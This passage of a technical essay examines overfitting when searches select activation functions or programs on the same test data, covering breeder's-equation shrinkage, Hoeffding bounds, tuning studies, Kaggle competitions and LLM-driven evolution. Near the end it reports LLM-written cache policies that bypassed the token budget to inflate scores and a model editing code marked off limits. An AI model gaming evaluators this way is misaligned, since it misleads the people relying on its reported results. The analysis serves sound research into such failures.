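| 0.32 points | 0.80 | 1.04 points | 0.83 | 0.21 |

Animal breeders deal with the same problem. A cow may give a lot of milk because of her genes or because of a good pasture, and her calves inherit only the genes. The breeder's equation predicts how much the next generation will improve:

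R = h²S

In the breeder's equation, R = h²S, the selection differential S is how far the chosen parents exceed the average of their generation, and the response R is how far their offspring exceed that same average. The heritability h² is the share of the variance that parents pass on. Replacing S with measured advantage, R with expected true advantage and h² with reliability gives the shrinkage formula. *Predictive Models for the Breeder Genetic Algorithm, I* (Mühlenbein and Schlierkamp-Voosen, 1993) applied the breeders' theory to genetic algorithms.

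A search that takes the top 15% of its candidates as parents, as Basirat and Roth's did, selects parents that average 1.55 standard deviations above the mean. In the example, S is 1.55 × 0.2 = 0.31 points. With h² = 0.36, the children should be about 0.11 points better than the previous generation. Stricter selection raises S but does not change h². If heritability is close to zero, the response is too, however strong the selection (Walsh, 2016, lecture notes).

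The match is exact only when children are as good as their parents. Crossover can break up a combination that worked, such as a negative half that suited one positive half, and the response is then smaller than the reliability suggests. Reliability is also specific to one population and one purpose. Iowa State University's *Selection Response* (2021), a plant-breeding text, says heritability has little meaning unless breeders specify the plants and the target environments. Similarly, a score can predict accuracy well on more CIFAR-10 images but poorly on another network.

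### Luck that offspring inherit

The child of a lucky function probably inherits some of its luck with the test images, but not its luck with the random seed. The child has a similar formula, which will probably suit the same images, but it doesn't get the trained weights.

A test set of limited size would produce a stable spread of scores between seeds even if all the networks were equally good. Picard's finding that the spread stopped shrinking once training had converged therefore doesn't establish his conclusion that some seeds are intrinsically better than others. To test whether they are, Jordan split the CIFAR-10 test images into two halves. After 64 epochs of training, the quarter of networks that did best on one half were only 0.02 points better than average on the other. Jordan estimated that true accuracy varied between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.033 points, compared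 with 0.149 for the test scores, so true differences account for about 5% of the variance in scores. If a seed reaches 95% when the average is 94.42%, only about 0.03 points of its 0.58-point lead are likely to be real.

With only four epochs of training, however, the test scores had a standard deviation of 0.56 points, and Jordan estimated that true accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.52. Some seeds did produce better networks, but every run used the same activation function, so a child function would inherit none of this advantage. If a search gave 320 equally good functions such a short trial, the winner would score about 1.6 points above the average. Its network would keep most of that lead on new photographs but lose it if retrained with a new seed. Activation searches often use short trials to save computing time, although few are as short as four epochs.

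Starting every network from the same weights doesn't remove the effect of chance on their scores. Basirat and Roth write that they initialized all their networks the same way to avoid random effects. Jordan repeated an earlier experiment in which changing a single bit of the starting weights produced the full variation between runs, although the result depended on the length of training. A new activation function disturbs training far more than one altered bit, so chance still affects each candidate's score differently.

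The correlations from the previous section roughly indicate the size of image luck. Only networks with the same function share that function's image luck, so the larger it is, the more the errors of networks that differ only in their seed should correlate, compared with those of networks of different design. Both correlations are about 0.6, but they come from different experiments, so there could easily be a small difference that these estimates don't show. A gap of 0.06 in the correlation would correspond to image luck with a standard deviation of about 0.06 points.

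Adding image luck of that size to the earlier example shows what happens to the parents' measured lead of 0.31 points:

| Source of the parents' lead | Variance | Share of the lead | In the children's score on the same images | In the children's true accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True quality | 0.0144 | 0.11 points | Stays | Stays |
| Image luck | 0.0036 | 0.03 points | Stays | Disappears |
| Seed luck | 0.0220 | 0.17 points | Disappears | Disappears |

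The children score 0.14 points above the previous generation, and a fifth of that gain is false. Retraining cannot reveal the false part, because the children have already been retrained. Over further generations, image luck builds up along with true quality. Its share of each new gain also tends to grow if the search runs out of real improvements, because selection can then act only on differences in image luck.

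Luck with the test images can therefore push a genetic algorithm's score above the best-of-320 estimate, which treats the candidates as unrelated draws. The search still cannot do better than the luckiest formula available. Among 41 billion equally good formulas, the luckiest would score about 6.7 standard deviations above average, or 0.4 points if the standard deviation is 0.06.

Seed luck makes selection less efficient, because many parents are selected by chance. It can also build up in the record score, though not in the population's average. Bingham and colleagues carried the top five functions of each generation into the next. Unless a search retrains such functions, their lucky scores can keep out better candidates.

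Basirat and Roth reported 93.13% for HardELiSH on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-56, against 92.43% for ReLU, a lead of 0.7 points. They had searched with a smaller network and trained the larger one afresh, so seed luck from the search cannot explain the lead. But HardELiSH was the best of the six functions they listed for that network, and the best of six equally good functions scores on average 1.27 standard deviations too high. With Jordan's standard deviation of 0.15 points across seeds, that is 0.19 points, and the lead looks real. The 2021 benchmark of 18 activation functions found a standard deviation of 0.34 points for ReLU on ResNet50, which would raise the figure to 0.43. A slightly unlucky run for ReLU could then explain the remaining 0.27 points. One run per function is not enough to tell whether the lead is real.

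### A bound on the worst case

All these estimates are averages, and they depend on assumptions about how candidates differ. A different calculation gives a limit that holds for any fixed list of functions. It starts with Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability. For a single network chosen without looking at the test images, the chance that its test accuracy differs from its true accuracy by ε or more is at most

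2e^(−2nε²)

The chance that at least one of N networks is that far off can't exceed the sum of their separate chances, which is at most 2N × e^(−2nε²). Setting this total equal to a small probability d and solving for ε gives the bound:

ε = √(ln(2N/d)/(2n))

With d = 0.05, the bound holds for 95% of test sets. For the 3,456 small formulas in Bingham and colleagues' search and a test set of 10,000 images, 2N/d is 138,240, and its natural logarithm is 11.84. Dividing that by 20,000 and taking the square root gives a bound of 0.024.

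| Possible candidates | Number | Largest error, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| One network | 1 | 1.4 points |
| Small formulas | 3,456 | 2.4 points |
| Larger formulas | About 41 billion | 3.8 points |
| Programs of 2,000 bits | 2^2000 | 26 points |

The bound grows slowly because it depends on the logarithm of N, which is proportional to the number of bits needed to specify a candidate. There are 12 million times as many larger formulas as small ones, yet the bound for them is less than 60% higher. A 2,000-bit program is only about 250 characters of text, but there are so many such programs that the bound gives almost no guarantee. One that scored 93% might have a true accuracy of 67%. Reducing the bound to one point would take about seven million test images.

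Basirat and Roth placed no limit on the length of their formulas, so their search has no fixed N. But none of the winners they published needs more than eight symbols when written with their eleven starting functions and eight operations. There are about 18 billion strings of up to eight such symbols, which gives a bound of 3.7 points. Strictly, the length limit should be set before the search, because a limit chosen to fit the winners depends on the test images.

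The bound does not depend on the order in which a search tries its candidates. For 95% of test sets, every score on the list is within ε of its true value before the search begins. A genetic algorithm may use earlier scores to choose the next candidate, but it always ends at some function on the list. Without such a list, we have to count every path the search might take. Mania and colleagues note that each score on n images can take n + 1 values, so a search that makes k tests has up to (n + 1)^(k−1) possible final candidates. For 320 tests on 10,000 images, this gives a bound of 38 points. The bound for the larger formulas is a tenth as large because most of those paths lead to the same 41 billion functions.

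This argument requires fixed training data and a fixed seed, so that each formula always produces the same network. If the search can also choose among 1,000 seeds, the list is 1,000 times longer, and the bound for the small formulas rises from 2.4 to 3.1 points. The list must also include everything else that people adjusted in response to the scores. These adjustments are easy to undercount. *Beyond algorithm hyperparameters* (Sauer, Boulesteix and colleagues, 2025) warns that people often try different ways of preparing their data without realising that this is a form of tuning.

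For a search over short formulas, the true error is probably much smaller than the bound. Hoeffding's inequality allows for networks with 50% accuracy, whose scores vary almost twice as much as those of networks with 93%. Adding up the chances also ignores that similar networks tend to be wrong together. Mania and colleagues calculated the effect of these simplifications. With ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, the formula above covers only about 550 models if every score must be within one point of the model's true accuracy. An exact calculation for models with 75.6% accuracy covers 257,397. Accounting for how often the models agree multiplies that number by about four, and for the best DARTS networks the factor was 12. The factor reached 34,000 under a stronger assumption, that all models get the easy images right and err independently on the others. Mania and colleagues acknowledge that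 real networks do not quite behave that way.

The bound covers only the gap between a test score and the score that the same evaluator would give on unlimited new images from the same source. It does not apply to other kinds of photographs, other networks or longer training, so the PANGAEA winner that collapsed on deeper networks did not violate it. The bound also does not protect against a faulty evaluator. GenProg "repaired" a sorting program by making it return an empty list, and that program would have passed the same check on a million new lists.

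## How much overfitting has been measured when the same data select many candidates?

When one dataset is used to choose among many candidates, the winner's score usually overstates its quality by less than a percentage point in large competitions, and by two or three points in searches with a few hundred validation items. The most detailed measurements come from hyperparameter optimisation, which automatically chooses settings that training does not adjust, such as the learning rate. Most of these searches were not evolutionary, but they kept whichever candidate scored best, as a genetic algorithm does.

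### Losing a better candidate

An inflated score does little harm if the winner is still the best candidate. Schneider and colleagues therefore measured overtuning, which occurs when a search ends with a candidate that is worse on held-out data than an earlier leader of the same search. An invented search with five candidates shows how this differs from meta-overfitting:

| Candidate | Score on the selection set | Score on held-out data | Leader when tried? |
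|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0% | 89.5% | Yes |
| 2 | 91.0% | 91.0% | Yes |
| 3 | 90.5% | 91.8% | No |
| 4 | 92.0% | 91.5% | Yes |
| 5 | 92.4% | 91.1% | Yes |

Candidate 5 wins with a selection score 1.3 points higher than its held-out score, and that gap is the meta-overfitting. Candidate 4, the previous leader, scored 0.4 points higher than candidate 5 on held-out data, so the overtuning is 0.4 points. Candidate 3 scored even higher on held-out data, but the overtuning calculation excludes it because it never led.

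To compare different searches, Schneider and colleagues divide the overtuning by the largest improvement that any leader made over the first candidate. Here that improvement is 91.5 − 89.5 = 2 points, so the search lost a fifth of what it had gained. If the result is above 1, the final candidate is worse than the first, which they call severe overtuning.

The overtuning analysis covered seven published collections of tuning runs that included both validation and test scores. All the runs tried settings at random or from a fixed grid, so no candidate descended from another. About 60% of runs had no overtuning. Another 10% lost less than a tenth of their improvement, 20% lost more than that but not all of it, and 10% had severe overtuning.

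These percentages leave out about 38.5% of all runs. Schneider and colleagues excluded runs in which no leader beat the first candidate by at least 0.1 points on the test data, because dividing by an improvement close to zero gives meaningless results. Many of the excluded runs may have had little to gain or lose, but the filter also removes any run in which every later leader was worse than the first candidate. The true rate of harmful searches could therefore be higher or lower than 10%.

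Overtuning also varied widely across the seven collections. In two of them, more than half of the runs had overtuning and over 15% had it severely. Three others, FCNet, LCBench and PD1, had very little. The runs in all three tuned neural networks, so these collections are the closest of the seven to a search for activation functions.

One collection of 14,400 random searches covered systematically varied conditions, which allowed a closer look at the causes of overtuning. Each search tried 500 candidates on a dataset of 500, 1,000 or 5,000 items. The odds of overtuning were about 47% lower with 5,000 items than with 500. The odds also depended on the scoring method. The simplest method holds back a fifth of the data for validation, while five-fold cross-validation splits the data into five parts and uses each part once for validation. Repeating five-fold cross-validation five times with new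 splits lowered the odds by 38% compared with the simplest method.

The learning algorithm made a larger difference than either. The odds were five times as high for CatBoost, which combines many decision trees, as for the Elastic Net, a simple linear model. Longer searches also raised the odds, but the effect levelled off, as one would expect if most of the chance gain in the best score comes from the first few dozen candidates.

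A search can have overtuning and still be worthwhile. Schneider and colleagues compare two hypothetical procedures. One tries a single setting, has no overtuning and ends with an error of 35%. The other tries ten settings and has overtuning, because it passes over an earlier leader with an error of 20%, but it still ends with an error of only 22%.

### Searches that learn from earlier scores

Random search uses scores only to pick a winner, so it can overfit only at that step. A genetic algorithm also uses them to decide what to try next, so its candidates can drift towards whatever suits the selection data. *Overfitting in Combined Algorithm Selection and Hyperparameter Optimization* (Schröder, Baratchi and van Rijn, 2025) measured this drift in Bayesian optimisation, which uses past scores to predict which candidates will do well.

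One study ran random search and Bayesian optimisation on 64 datasets, with 250 candidates per search and 100 repetitions. Each candidate was a complete procedure for processing the data and training a model. For the larger datasets, the selection set had 500 items and the test set had all the remaining items.

To isolate the drift, they compared the validation and test scores of every candidate, not only the winner. In a random search, the 250th candidate does not depend on the scores of the first 249, so its validation score should be right on average. If later candidates have larger gaps between the two scores than earlier ones, the search must be adapting to the validation data.

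On one dataset of 48,842 records, the early candidates in a Bayesian optimisation run had accurate scores on average, but the last ones scored about 0.8 points too high, and the winner scored 2.2 points too high. The search's adaptation to earlier scores therefore explains perhaps a third of the winner's excess, and picking the luckiest candidate explains the rest. Ten-fold cross-validation reduced the excess to 0.5 points for the last candidates and 1.3 points for the winner.

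Other datasets gave similar results. The winner's average gap was 3.3 points on 29 datasets with two classes and 2.9 points on 19 datasets with more classes, with a median of 2.3 in both groups. Schröder and colleagues found statistically significant adaptation in 25 of the 29 and 16 of the 19, but in only 3 of 16 datasets where the task was to predict a number.

A larger selection set reduced the effect of luck in picking a winner more than it reduced the search's adaptation to the set. In the same 48,842-record dataset, the gap for Bayesian optimisation was 1.1 times the gap for random search when both used 100 validation items, and 3.3 times when both used 5,000. Bingham and colleagues selected activation functions on 5,000 images, and a set of that size does not rule out adaptation. However, the ratio rises partly because the gap for random search becomes so small, and Bayesian optimisation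 still found better models.

Schneider and colleagues' results help explain how a search can overfit more often and still do better. Two Bayesian optimisers had 9% and 21% higher odds of overtuning than random search, but when overtuning occurred, the relative loss was about a quarter smaller. Schneider and colleagues suggest that the optimiser's predictive model may smooth out some of the noise in the scores. An ordinary genetic algorithm also adapts to the scores but has no such model, so it may overtune more often without the reduction in loss.

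### New test sets for old benchmarks

Long before these studies, many researchers worried that years of competition had made the standard image benchmarks unreliable. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) checked this by building new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and running existing networks on them. They collected 2,000 images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet from the same sources as the originals, following the original procedures as closely as they could.

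| Network | Benchmark | Original score | New score | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyramidNet with AutoAugment | CIFAR-10 | 98.4% | 95.5% | 1 | 1 |
| Wide ResNet-28-10 | CIFAR-10 | 95.9% | 89.7% | 16 | 14 |
| ResNet-110 | CIFAR-10 | 93.5% | 85.2% | 23 | 24 |
| PNASNet | ImageNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet | ImageNet | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | ImageNet | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
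| AlexNet | ImageNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

Every network did worse on the new images, by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The pattern across networks suggests that tuning on the old images did not cause these drops. Newer networks had been through more rounds of that tuning, so if it had caused the drops, their gains over older networks should have been smaller on the new images. Instead, each extra point on the old images corresponded to about 1.7 points on the new ones for CIFAR-10 and 1.1 for ImageNet.

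Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were a little harder. They had asked online workers which images matched a given label, and had chosen new images that workers selected about as often as the old ones. The average ImageNet score was 11.8 points lower on these images than on the original set, but 2.1 points higher when they used the images that workers selected most often. A small change in how people choose the images can therefore affect scores more than a decade of tuning.

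*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) later explained why the new images were harder. Only about ten workers had judged each image, so the selection rates were noisy. The new images came from a large pool with many unclear pictures, and some of those got a high rate by luck, so the test set itself was subject to the winner's curse. When 40 new workers judged each image, they selected the old images 85.2% of the time and the new ones 80.7%, although the first measurements had put the new ones slightly ahead. Correcting for this bias left only 3.6 of the 11.7 points unexplained, give or take 1.5. That leaves much less room for overfitting on ImageNet, but the study did not re-examine CIFAR-10.

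This is strong evidence that benchmark progress was real, but weaker evidence against small amounts of overfitting. Recht and colleagues acknowledge that tuning might have inflated all the scores by about the same amount, which would not change the slope. Harder images can also hide some overfitting by widening the gaps between networks' scores. For example, if a fifth of each gain on CIFAR-10 were luck and the harder images multiplied the real gains by 2.1, the slope would still be about 1.7.

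The new test sets also have too few images to check leads as small as those between activation functions. With 2,000 images, a score near 90% has a standard error of 0.67 points. The rankings held because the networks differed by many points. But near the top of the ImageNet list, PNASNet had led NASNet by only 0.4 points. On the new images, their scores were within a tenth of a point of each other, and NASNet ranked ahead.

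### Competitions with a second test set

Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions, avoids the problem of harder images by normally dividing each test set at random into a public part and a private part. Competitors see their scores on the public part while they work, and their scores on the private part decide the final ranking. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) compared the public and private scores in 120 competitions.

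In most of the 34 competitions scored by accuracy, which were examined most closely, the average difference between public and private scores was within two points, and either score was about equally likely to be higher. Five competitions had larger gaps, and all five had unusual data. One had a public test set of only 90 items, two had private sets of 100 and 209, one drew its 4,000 test items from just seven people, and one had not divided its data at random.

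An average over all submissions is a weak test of the winner's curse, because most submissions never led. So Roelofs and colleagues also looked at the top 10% of submissions by public score in the four accuracy competitions with the most submissions. Public and private scores matched closely in two of them. The public score was about a percentage point higher than the private score in the third and about a percentage point lower in the fourth.

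A finer statistical test detected some adaptation. The differences were closest to what chance alone would produce for competitors' first submissions, and furthest from it for the top submissions. But the effects were too small to change the competitions' conclusions, and Roelofs and colleagues suggest that a test set of at least 10,000 items gives reasonable protection.

Even a small effect can change who wins. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes a Kaggle contest on Higgs boson data with close to 2,000 participants. Lubos Motl's team led the public ranking but came eighth in the final one. The team said it had adjusted its settings semi-automatically to raise the public score, which is roughly what an automated search does. Its public results had a sharp peak that was missing from the private ones.

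*Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) plots more competitions in which the two scores diverged. It includes some of them because of the size of the gap, so they don't show how common such gaps are.

### Searches over network designs

Architecture search is closer to the evolution of activation functions because it also chooses part of a network automatically. The most useful check on such a search is to compare its winners with random candidates from the same space. If the winners barely beat them, there was little real improvement for the search to find, and luck can explain much of the winners' lead.

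Mania and colleagues compared 20 designs picked at random from those that DARTS had evaluated on CIFAR-10 with the 20 that DARTS rated highest. The random designs averaged 96.8% accuracy, and the top-rated ones averaged 96.9%. This suggests that the choice among good designs mattered little, though it is not a full test against random search because the random designs had already been through the DARTS search.

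In searches for activation functions, evolution beat random search by more than three points on Basirat and Roth's small network, but by only 0.2 points in Bingham and colleagues' final test on CIFAR-10.

Some products of automated search have performed well on new images. AutoAugment, a search for rules to distort training images, helped produce the CIFAR-10 network that ranked first on both the old and new test sets, with accuracy only 2.9 points lower on the new one. NASNet and PNASNet, which came from architecture searches on CIFAR-10 rather than ImageNet, both ranked among the top three on Recht and colleagues' new ImageNet set. Their success shows that a searched design can transfer to another dataset, but it doesn't show that selecting designs on a benchmark's own test images is safe.

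### Research agents that tune against validation data

Language-model agents can now search over entire machine-learning programs by writing a program, scoring it on validation data and revising it, often hundreds of times. MLE-bench tests such agents on past Kaggle competitions. *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning* (Toledo, Hambardzumyan et al., 2025) compared greedy, tree-based and evolutionary ways of choosing which program to revise next. The best agent in the study won a medal in 47.7% of attempts on a smaller version of MLE-bench, up from 39.6% for the previous best.

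The same work found a gap between validation and test scores. According to *ScienceFlow* (2026), this gap can lead the agent to keep improving programs that only appear good. *ScienceFlow* also notes that evolutionary and tree-based search helped only marginally when used with the revision steps of an earlier agent, AIDE. Similarly, in *FML-bench* (2026), an agent that always built on its best program so far nearly matched the best tree-search agent on 18 research tasks, and both did much better than the other four agents.

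A later paper from Meta, *AIRA2* (2026), whose team includes one of Toledo's co-authors, lists falling performance in long searches as a known problem of research agents. It reports that the apparent overfitting came from noise in the evaluation, not from agents memorising the data. With a more consistent evaluation method, the new agent's average percentile rank on 30 MLE-bench competitions rose from 81.5% after 24 hours to 83.1% after 72 hours.

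This finding does not make the earlier gap harmless, because an agent that selects programs by noisy scores will still discard better programs for worse ones that scored well by luck. But if noise causes the gap, more reliable scoring should help, and there is less reason to stop the search early.

### Why the measurements differ

Much of the disagreement comes from the size of the selection set. The table applies the previous section's estimate for equally good candidates to three of the cases, using the error correlation of 0.6 found in image networks. Other kinds of models could have a different correlation.

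| Search | Selection items | Candidates | Expected overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of Schröder and colleagues' searches | 500 | 250 | 2.8 points |
| Basirat and Roth's first search | 10,000 | Up to 320 | 0.5 points |
| The Kaggle accuracy competition with the most submissions | 249,344 | 35,247 | At most 0.3 points |

The Kaggle competition had over a hundred times as many candidates as the other two, but its test set was so large that chance had little effect on their scores. Schröder and colleagues measured a gap of 2.2 points in the example above, which is close to the estimate considering that their candidates were not equally good.

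Overfitting also depends on how much the candidates differ. Schröder and colleagues' search could choose among 17 kinds of classifier and many ways of preparing the data, and a research agent can rewrite the whole program. Such candidates are likely to make different mistakes, so luck can have a larger effect on which one scores best. An activation search changes only one formula in the network, so its candidates should make many of the same mistakes.

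Repeated use of a test set also seems to cause less overfitting when there are many classes. Schneider and colleagues cite theoretical work that found this, and Schröder and colleagues found significantly less adaptation in datasets with more than two classes.

Human researchers may also extract less information from a test set than an algorithm does. Recht and colleagues note that researchers tend to build on a method only if it beats the previous best, which limits how much the test scores can influence their choices. Recht and colleagues could not tell whether this limit or the similarity of the networks explained their results. A genetic algorithm uses the scores more fully because they determine which candidates become parents in every generation.

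None of these studies searched for activation functions, but such searches meet most of the conditions that limit overfitting: thousands of images, similar networks, short formulas and ten or more classes. An inflation of about half a point is therefore more plausible than one of three points. Whether that matters depends on how much improvement was possible. Schneider and colleagues excluded runs that improved by less than 0.1 points because the improvement was too small to measure a loss against. Bingham and colleagues' best evolved function gained only 0.1 points over ReLU on the CIFAR-10 test images.

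## What changes when a language model writes the candidates?

Short formulas and similar networks limit the effect of luck in an activation search to about half a percentage point. A newer method, LLM-driven evolutionary search, replaces the short formulas with computer code written by a large language model. The search program gives the model some high-scoring candidates from earlier rounds and prompts it to write a better one. The program then runs and scores the new code, and keeps it if the score is good enough. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve works this way, and OpenEvolve is a similar open-source engine.

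The language model takes over mutation and crossover. A random change to a program usually breaks it, but a model can write a working program that borrows from published ideas. Unrestricted code can also do things that a formula can't, such as store a table of answers, define new kinds of object or replace a function that the scoring code relies on.

### A search over any Python function

Vitvitskyi and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to search for activation functions. A candidate could be any Python function that takes an array of numbers and returns an array of the same size. Earlier searches had combined operations from a fixed list, while this one started from ReLU and let the language model write the candidates. They instructed the model to act as a senior researcher in robustness and to justify each proposal mathematically.

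To score a candidate, the program trained a small network with three hidden layers of 64 units for 50 steps, using 128 examples per step. The network had to learn a mathematical function, such as a polynomial, a product of sine waves or an equation from Richard Feynman's physics lectures. The program then tested the network on inputs outside its training range. For example, it might train the network on inputs between 0 and 0.5 and test it on inputs between 0.5 and 1, or train it on inputs between 0 and 1 and test it on inputs between −1 and 0. The candidate's fitness was the negative of the mean squared error on the test inputs.

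Vitvitskyi and colleagues used small artificial tasks because they need little compute and avoid tuning a function to one standard dataset. They scored on unfamiliar inputs to favour functions that help a network generalise.

They also set a hard limit on the number of arithmetic operations, so that training with a new function would take about as much compute as training with ReLU. The limit did not cover memory, and some of the functions later ran out of memory on larger networks. Similarly, GenProg had produced programs that stayed within a limit on processor time by sleeping.

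A typical run began by rediscovering functions from the literature, such as Swish. It then combined familiar pieces, including polynomials, square roots and leaky ReLU, a version of ReLU with a slight slope for negative inputs. Vitvitskyi and colleagues judge that this stage offered the best balance between score and usefulness on other tasks. Soon afterwards, the model wrote functions that were no longer pointwise, because they computed simple statistics over the whole batch of inputs. Later ones used several statistics at once. These elaborate functions scored extremely well but heavily overfitted the artificial tasks. The fitness score favoured them over the earlier functions, so it could not be used to decide where to stop.

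### How the winners did on real tasks

Vitvitskyi and colleagues chose nine promising functions, including the rediscovered GELU, and compared them with ReLU on four standard benchmarks. The table lists six of the nine. Its errors are in thousandths, averaged over four artificial datasets, and its ImageNet accuracies come from a ResNet-50 trained from scratch.

| Function | Inputs it uses | Error on artificial tasks | ImageNet accuracy |
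|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric Phase-Flipped | Neighbouring values in the layer | 2.0 | 0.1% |
| Turbulent | Mean and spread of the whole batch | 29.8 | 61.0% |
| GMTU | One number | 51.9 | 67.6% |
| GELUSine | One number | 54.7 | 74.5% |
| GELU-Sinc-Perturbation | One number | 68.7 | 73.9% |
| GELU | One number | 78.8 | 74.5% |
| ReLU | One number | 93.1 | 73.5% |

The three functions with the lowest errors on the artificial tasks did worst on ImageNet. Symmetric Phase-Flipped had about a fiftieth of ReLU's error on those tasks but did no better than guessing among ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The turbulent function had less than a third of ReLU's error but lost 12.5 percentage points on ImageNet and 6.1 on CIFAR-10.

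The four functions at the bottom of the table differ much less. GELUSine adds a small wave to GELU, and GELU-Sinc-Perturbation multiplies GELU by a wave that fades away from zero:

GELUSine(x) = GELU(x) + 0.1 sin x

GELU-Sinc-Perturbation(x) = GELU(x) × (1 + sin(πx)/(2πx))

Both stay close to GELU for large inputs. The second formula equals GELU at x = 1 and x = 2, and is about 11% lower at x = 1.5.

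Vitvitskyi and colleagues name GELU-Sinc-Perturbation the best function overall because of its results on the other two benchmarks. CLRS-30 trains a network to imitate algorithms such as sorting, here on inputs of up to 16 items, and tests it on inputs of 64 items. In ogbg-molhiv, a network predicts whether a molecule inhibits HIV, and the test molecules have unfamiliar structures.

| Function | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | CLRS-30 | ogbg-molhiv (1 is perfect) |
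|---|---|---|---|---|
| GELU-Sinc-Perturbation | 94.8% | 73.9% | 88.7% | 0.776 |
| GELU | 94.8% | 74.5% | 87.4% | 0.758 |
| GELUSine | 94.6% | 74.5% | 86.7% | 0.765 |
| ReLU | 94.7% | 73.5% | 86.2% | 0.756 |
| Turbulent | 88.6% | 61.0% | 83.3% | 0.755 |

GELU-Sinc-Perturbation beat ReLU on all four benchmarks, so it did transfer. Compared with GELU, which people designed years earlier, it scored higher on the two benchmarks that test generalisation to unfamiliar inputs, the same on CIFAR-10 and 0.6 points lower on ImageNet.

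These gains are weaker evidence than the turbulent function's failure. Vitvitskyi and colleagues picked the best of ten functions by comparing them on the four benchmarks, so the benchmarks became a second selection set. They report no spread across training runs, and no result on an untouched test to confirm the winner's lead of 1.3 points over GELU on CLRS-30. Several of the ten failed badly on images, which left only a few serious contenders, so luck had less influence on the choice than if all ten had been close. Still, repeating the training with new seeds could plausibly shrink the lead.

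The language model's prior knowledge may also explain some of the transfer. Its comment on GELUSine calls GELU "a proven SOTA activation function", meaning state of the art. The model had evidently learned from published work on GELU, which researchers had tested on image benchmarks for years. A variant close to GELU is likely to do well on images too, so GELUSine's good ImageNet score is weak evidence that the artificial tasks predict performance on images.

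### Exploitation, specialisation or luck?

Chance cannot explain the turbulent function's 12.5-point loss on ImageNet. With 50,000 validation images, a score near 74% has a standard error of only about 0.2 points. Nor was the function's success on the artificial tasks due to chance. Each run of AlphaEvolve used only one dataset, and the turbulent function came from a run on the Feynman equations. It also had a lower error than GELU on the other three datasets, although these did influence the choice of the nine finalists.

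The pattern fits specialisation. The function had a real advantage in small networks that trained briefly and had to extrapolate smooth curves, but not in large networks that classified images.

The turbulent function's use of batch statistics also comes close to an exploit. In the artificial tasks, all the test inputs came from outside the training range, so a whole batch shifted together. The function contains a ripple that is strongest for inputs near the batch's mean. When the inputs shift, the ripple can move with them, which a pointwise function cannot do. Ofria's digital organisms had gained a similar advantage from inputs that revealed when they were being tested. However, the evaluator was not broken, and the rules allowed a function to use the batch. One way to measure the effect would be to mix familiar and unfamiliar inputs in the same batch and check whether the function's error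 rises, which would show that it had relied on the batch's make-up. Vitvitskyi and colleagues do not report such a test.

They blame batch statistics for most of the failures, but their code suggests this is only part of the explanation. The main text lists four elaborate functions as using batch statistics. In the code, two of the four treat each number separately, and an appendix classifies both as scalar functions. The other two combine values within a layer. Of the nine finalists, only the turbulent function averages over the batch.

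GMTU is the clearest counterexample, because it is pointwise and still lost about six points to ReLU on ImageNet. Its formula is short:

GMTU(x) = tanh(1.5x) × e^(−0.2x²) + 0.1x

GMTU's output rises to about 0.84 near x = 1, falls to about 0.43 near x = 3.7, then climbs with a slope of at most 0.1. A bump like this can help a three-layer network fit wavy curves, and GMTU came from a run on products of sine waves. In a deep network, however, such small slopes can shrink the gradients that the early layers need. The turbulent function also flattens. Apart from its ripple, it grows like ln(1 + |x|/2), whose slope at x = 10 is about 0.08. For large positive inputs, GELU's slope stays close to 1, GELUSine's stays between about 0.9 and 1.1, and GELU-Sinc-Perturbation's swings between about 0.5 and 1.5 but averages 1. The shapes of the curves may therefore explain the ImageNet results just as well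 as the batch statistics do. Retraining the network with the batch term removed from the turbulent function would help to separate the two explanations.

Scoring candidates on unfamiliar inputs did not prevent any of this. Each network was tested on a range it had not seen in training, but the search scored every generation on the same kinds of shift. An out-of-distribution test set used for selection favours functions that handle its particular shift, and moving from polynomials to photographs is a different shift.

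The most elaborate functions may actually improve extrapolation. Phase-Locked Entropic Repulsion, one of the two that treat each number separately, scored 89.1% on CLRS-30, slightly above the declared winner. But it ran out of memory on the other three benchmarks.

### A cache policy that discarded nothing

Vitvitskyi and colleagues report no score tampering by any of these activation functions. Other LLM-driven searches have produced clear exploits of the evaluator, which affected scores much more than luck did.

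*Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (Poudel, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an example that came from a tiny edit. When a language model reads a long prompt, it stores intermediate results for every token, or piece of text, in a cache. The cache takes up a lot of memory, so an eviction policy decides which tokens to drop. Poudel and colleagues used OpenEvolve to write such policies and scored each by how well the model could still answer questions about the prompt.

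In two of four runs, the best policy supposedly discarded 88% of the cache but scored 95.6, almost matching the model's 95.7 with the whole cache. This made the researchers suspicious, so they checked individual tokens and found that both policies kept all of them.

Suppose five tokens have importance scores of 7, 2, 9, 1 and 4, and the policy may keep two. The original code rearranged the token numbers so that the two most important came last, for instance 4, 2, 5, 1, 3. It then kept only the last two, tokens 1 and 3. The language model's edit removed this second step, so the policy returned all five numbers. The evaluator did not check how many tokens the policy returned.

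| Policy | Reported score | Score with the budget enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Whole cache, nothing discarded | 95.7 | Not applicable |
| Best policy of one run | 95.6 | 68.2 |
| Best policy of another run | 95.6 | 27.0 |
| The researchers' main policy | 84.6 | 84.6 |

The exploit inflated the two scores by 27 and 69 points. It also hid the difference between a mediocre policy and a useless one.

Removing one short expression was enough for this exploit, so it did not require a clever language model. GenProg, which could only delete and copy code, might have found it too. In a later run, the model rewrote code that the starting program had marked as off limits. OpenEvolve's default prompt did not mention the markers, and the part of the engine that applied edits did not check them.

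### Scorers that accepted unfinished work

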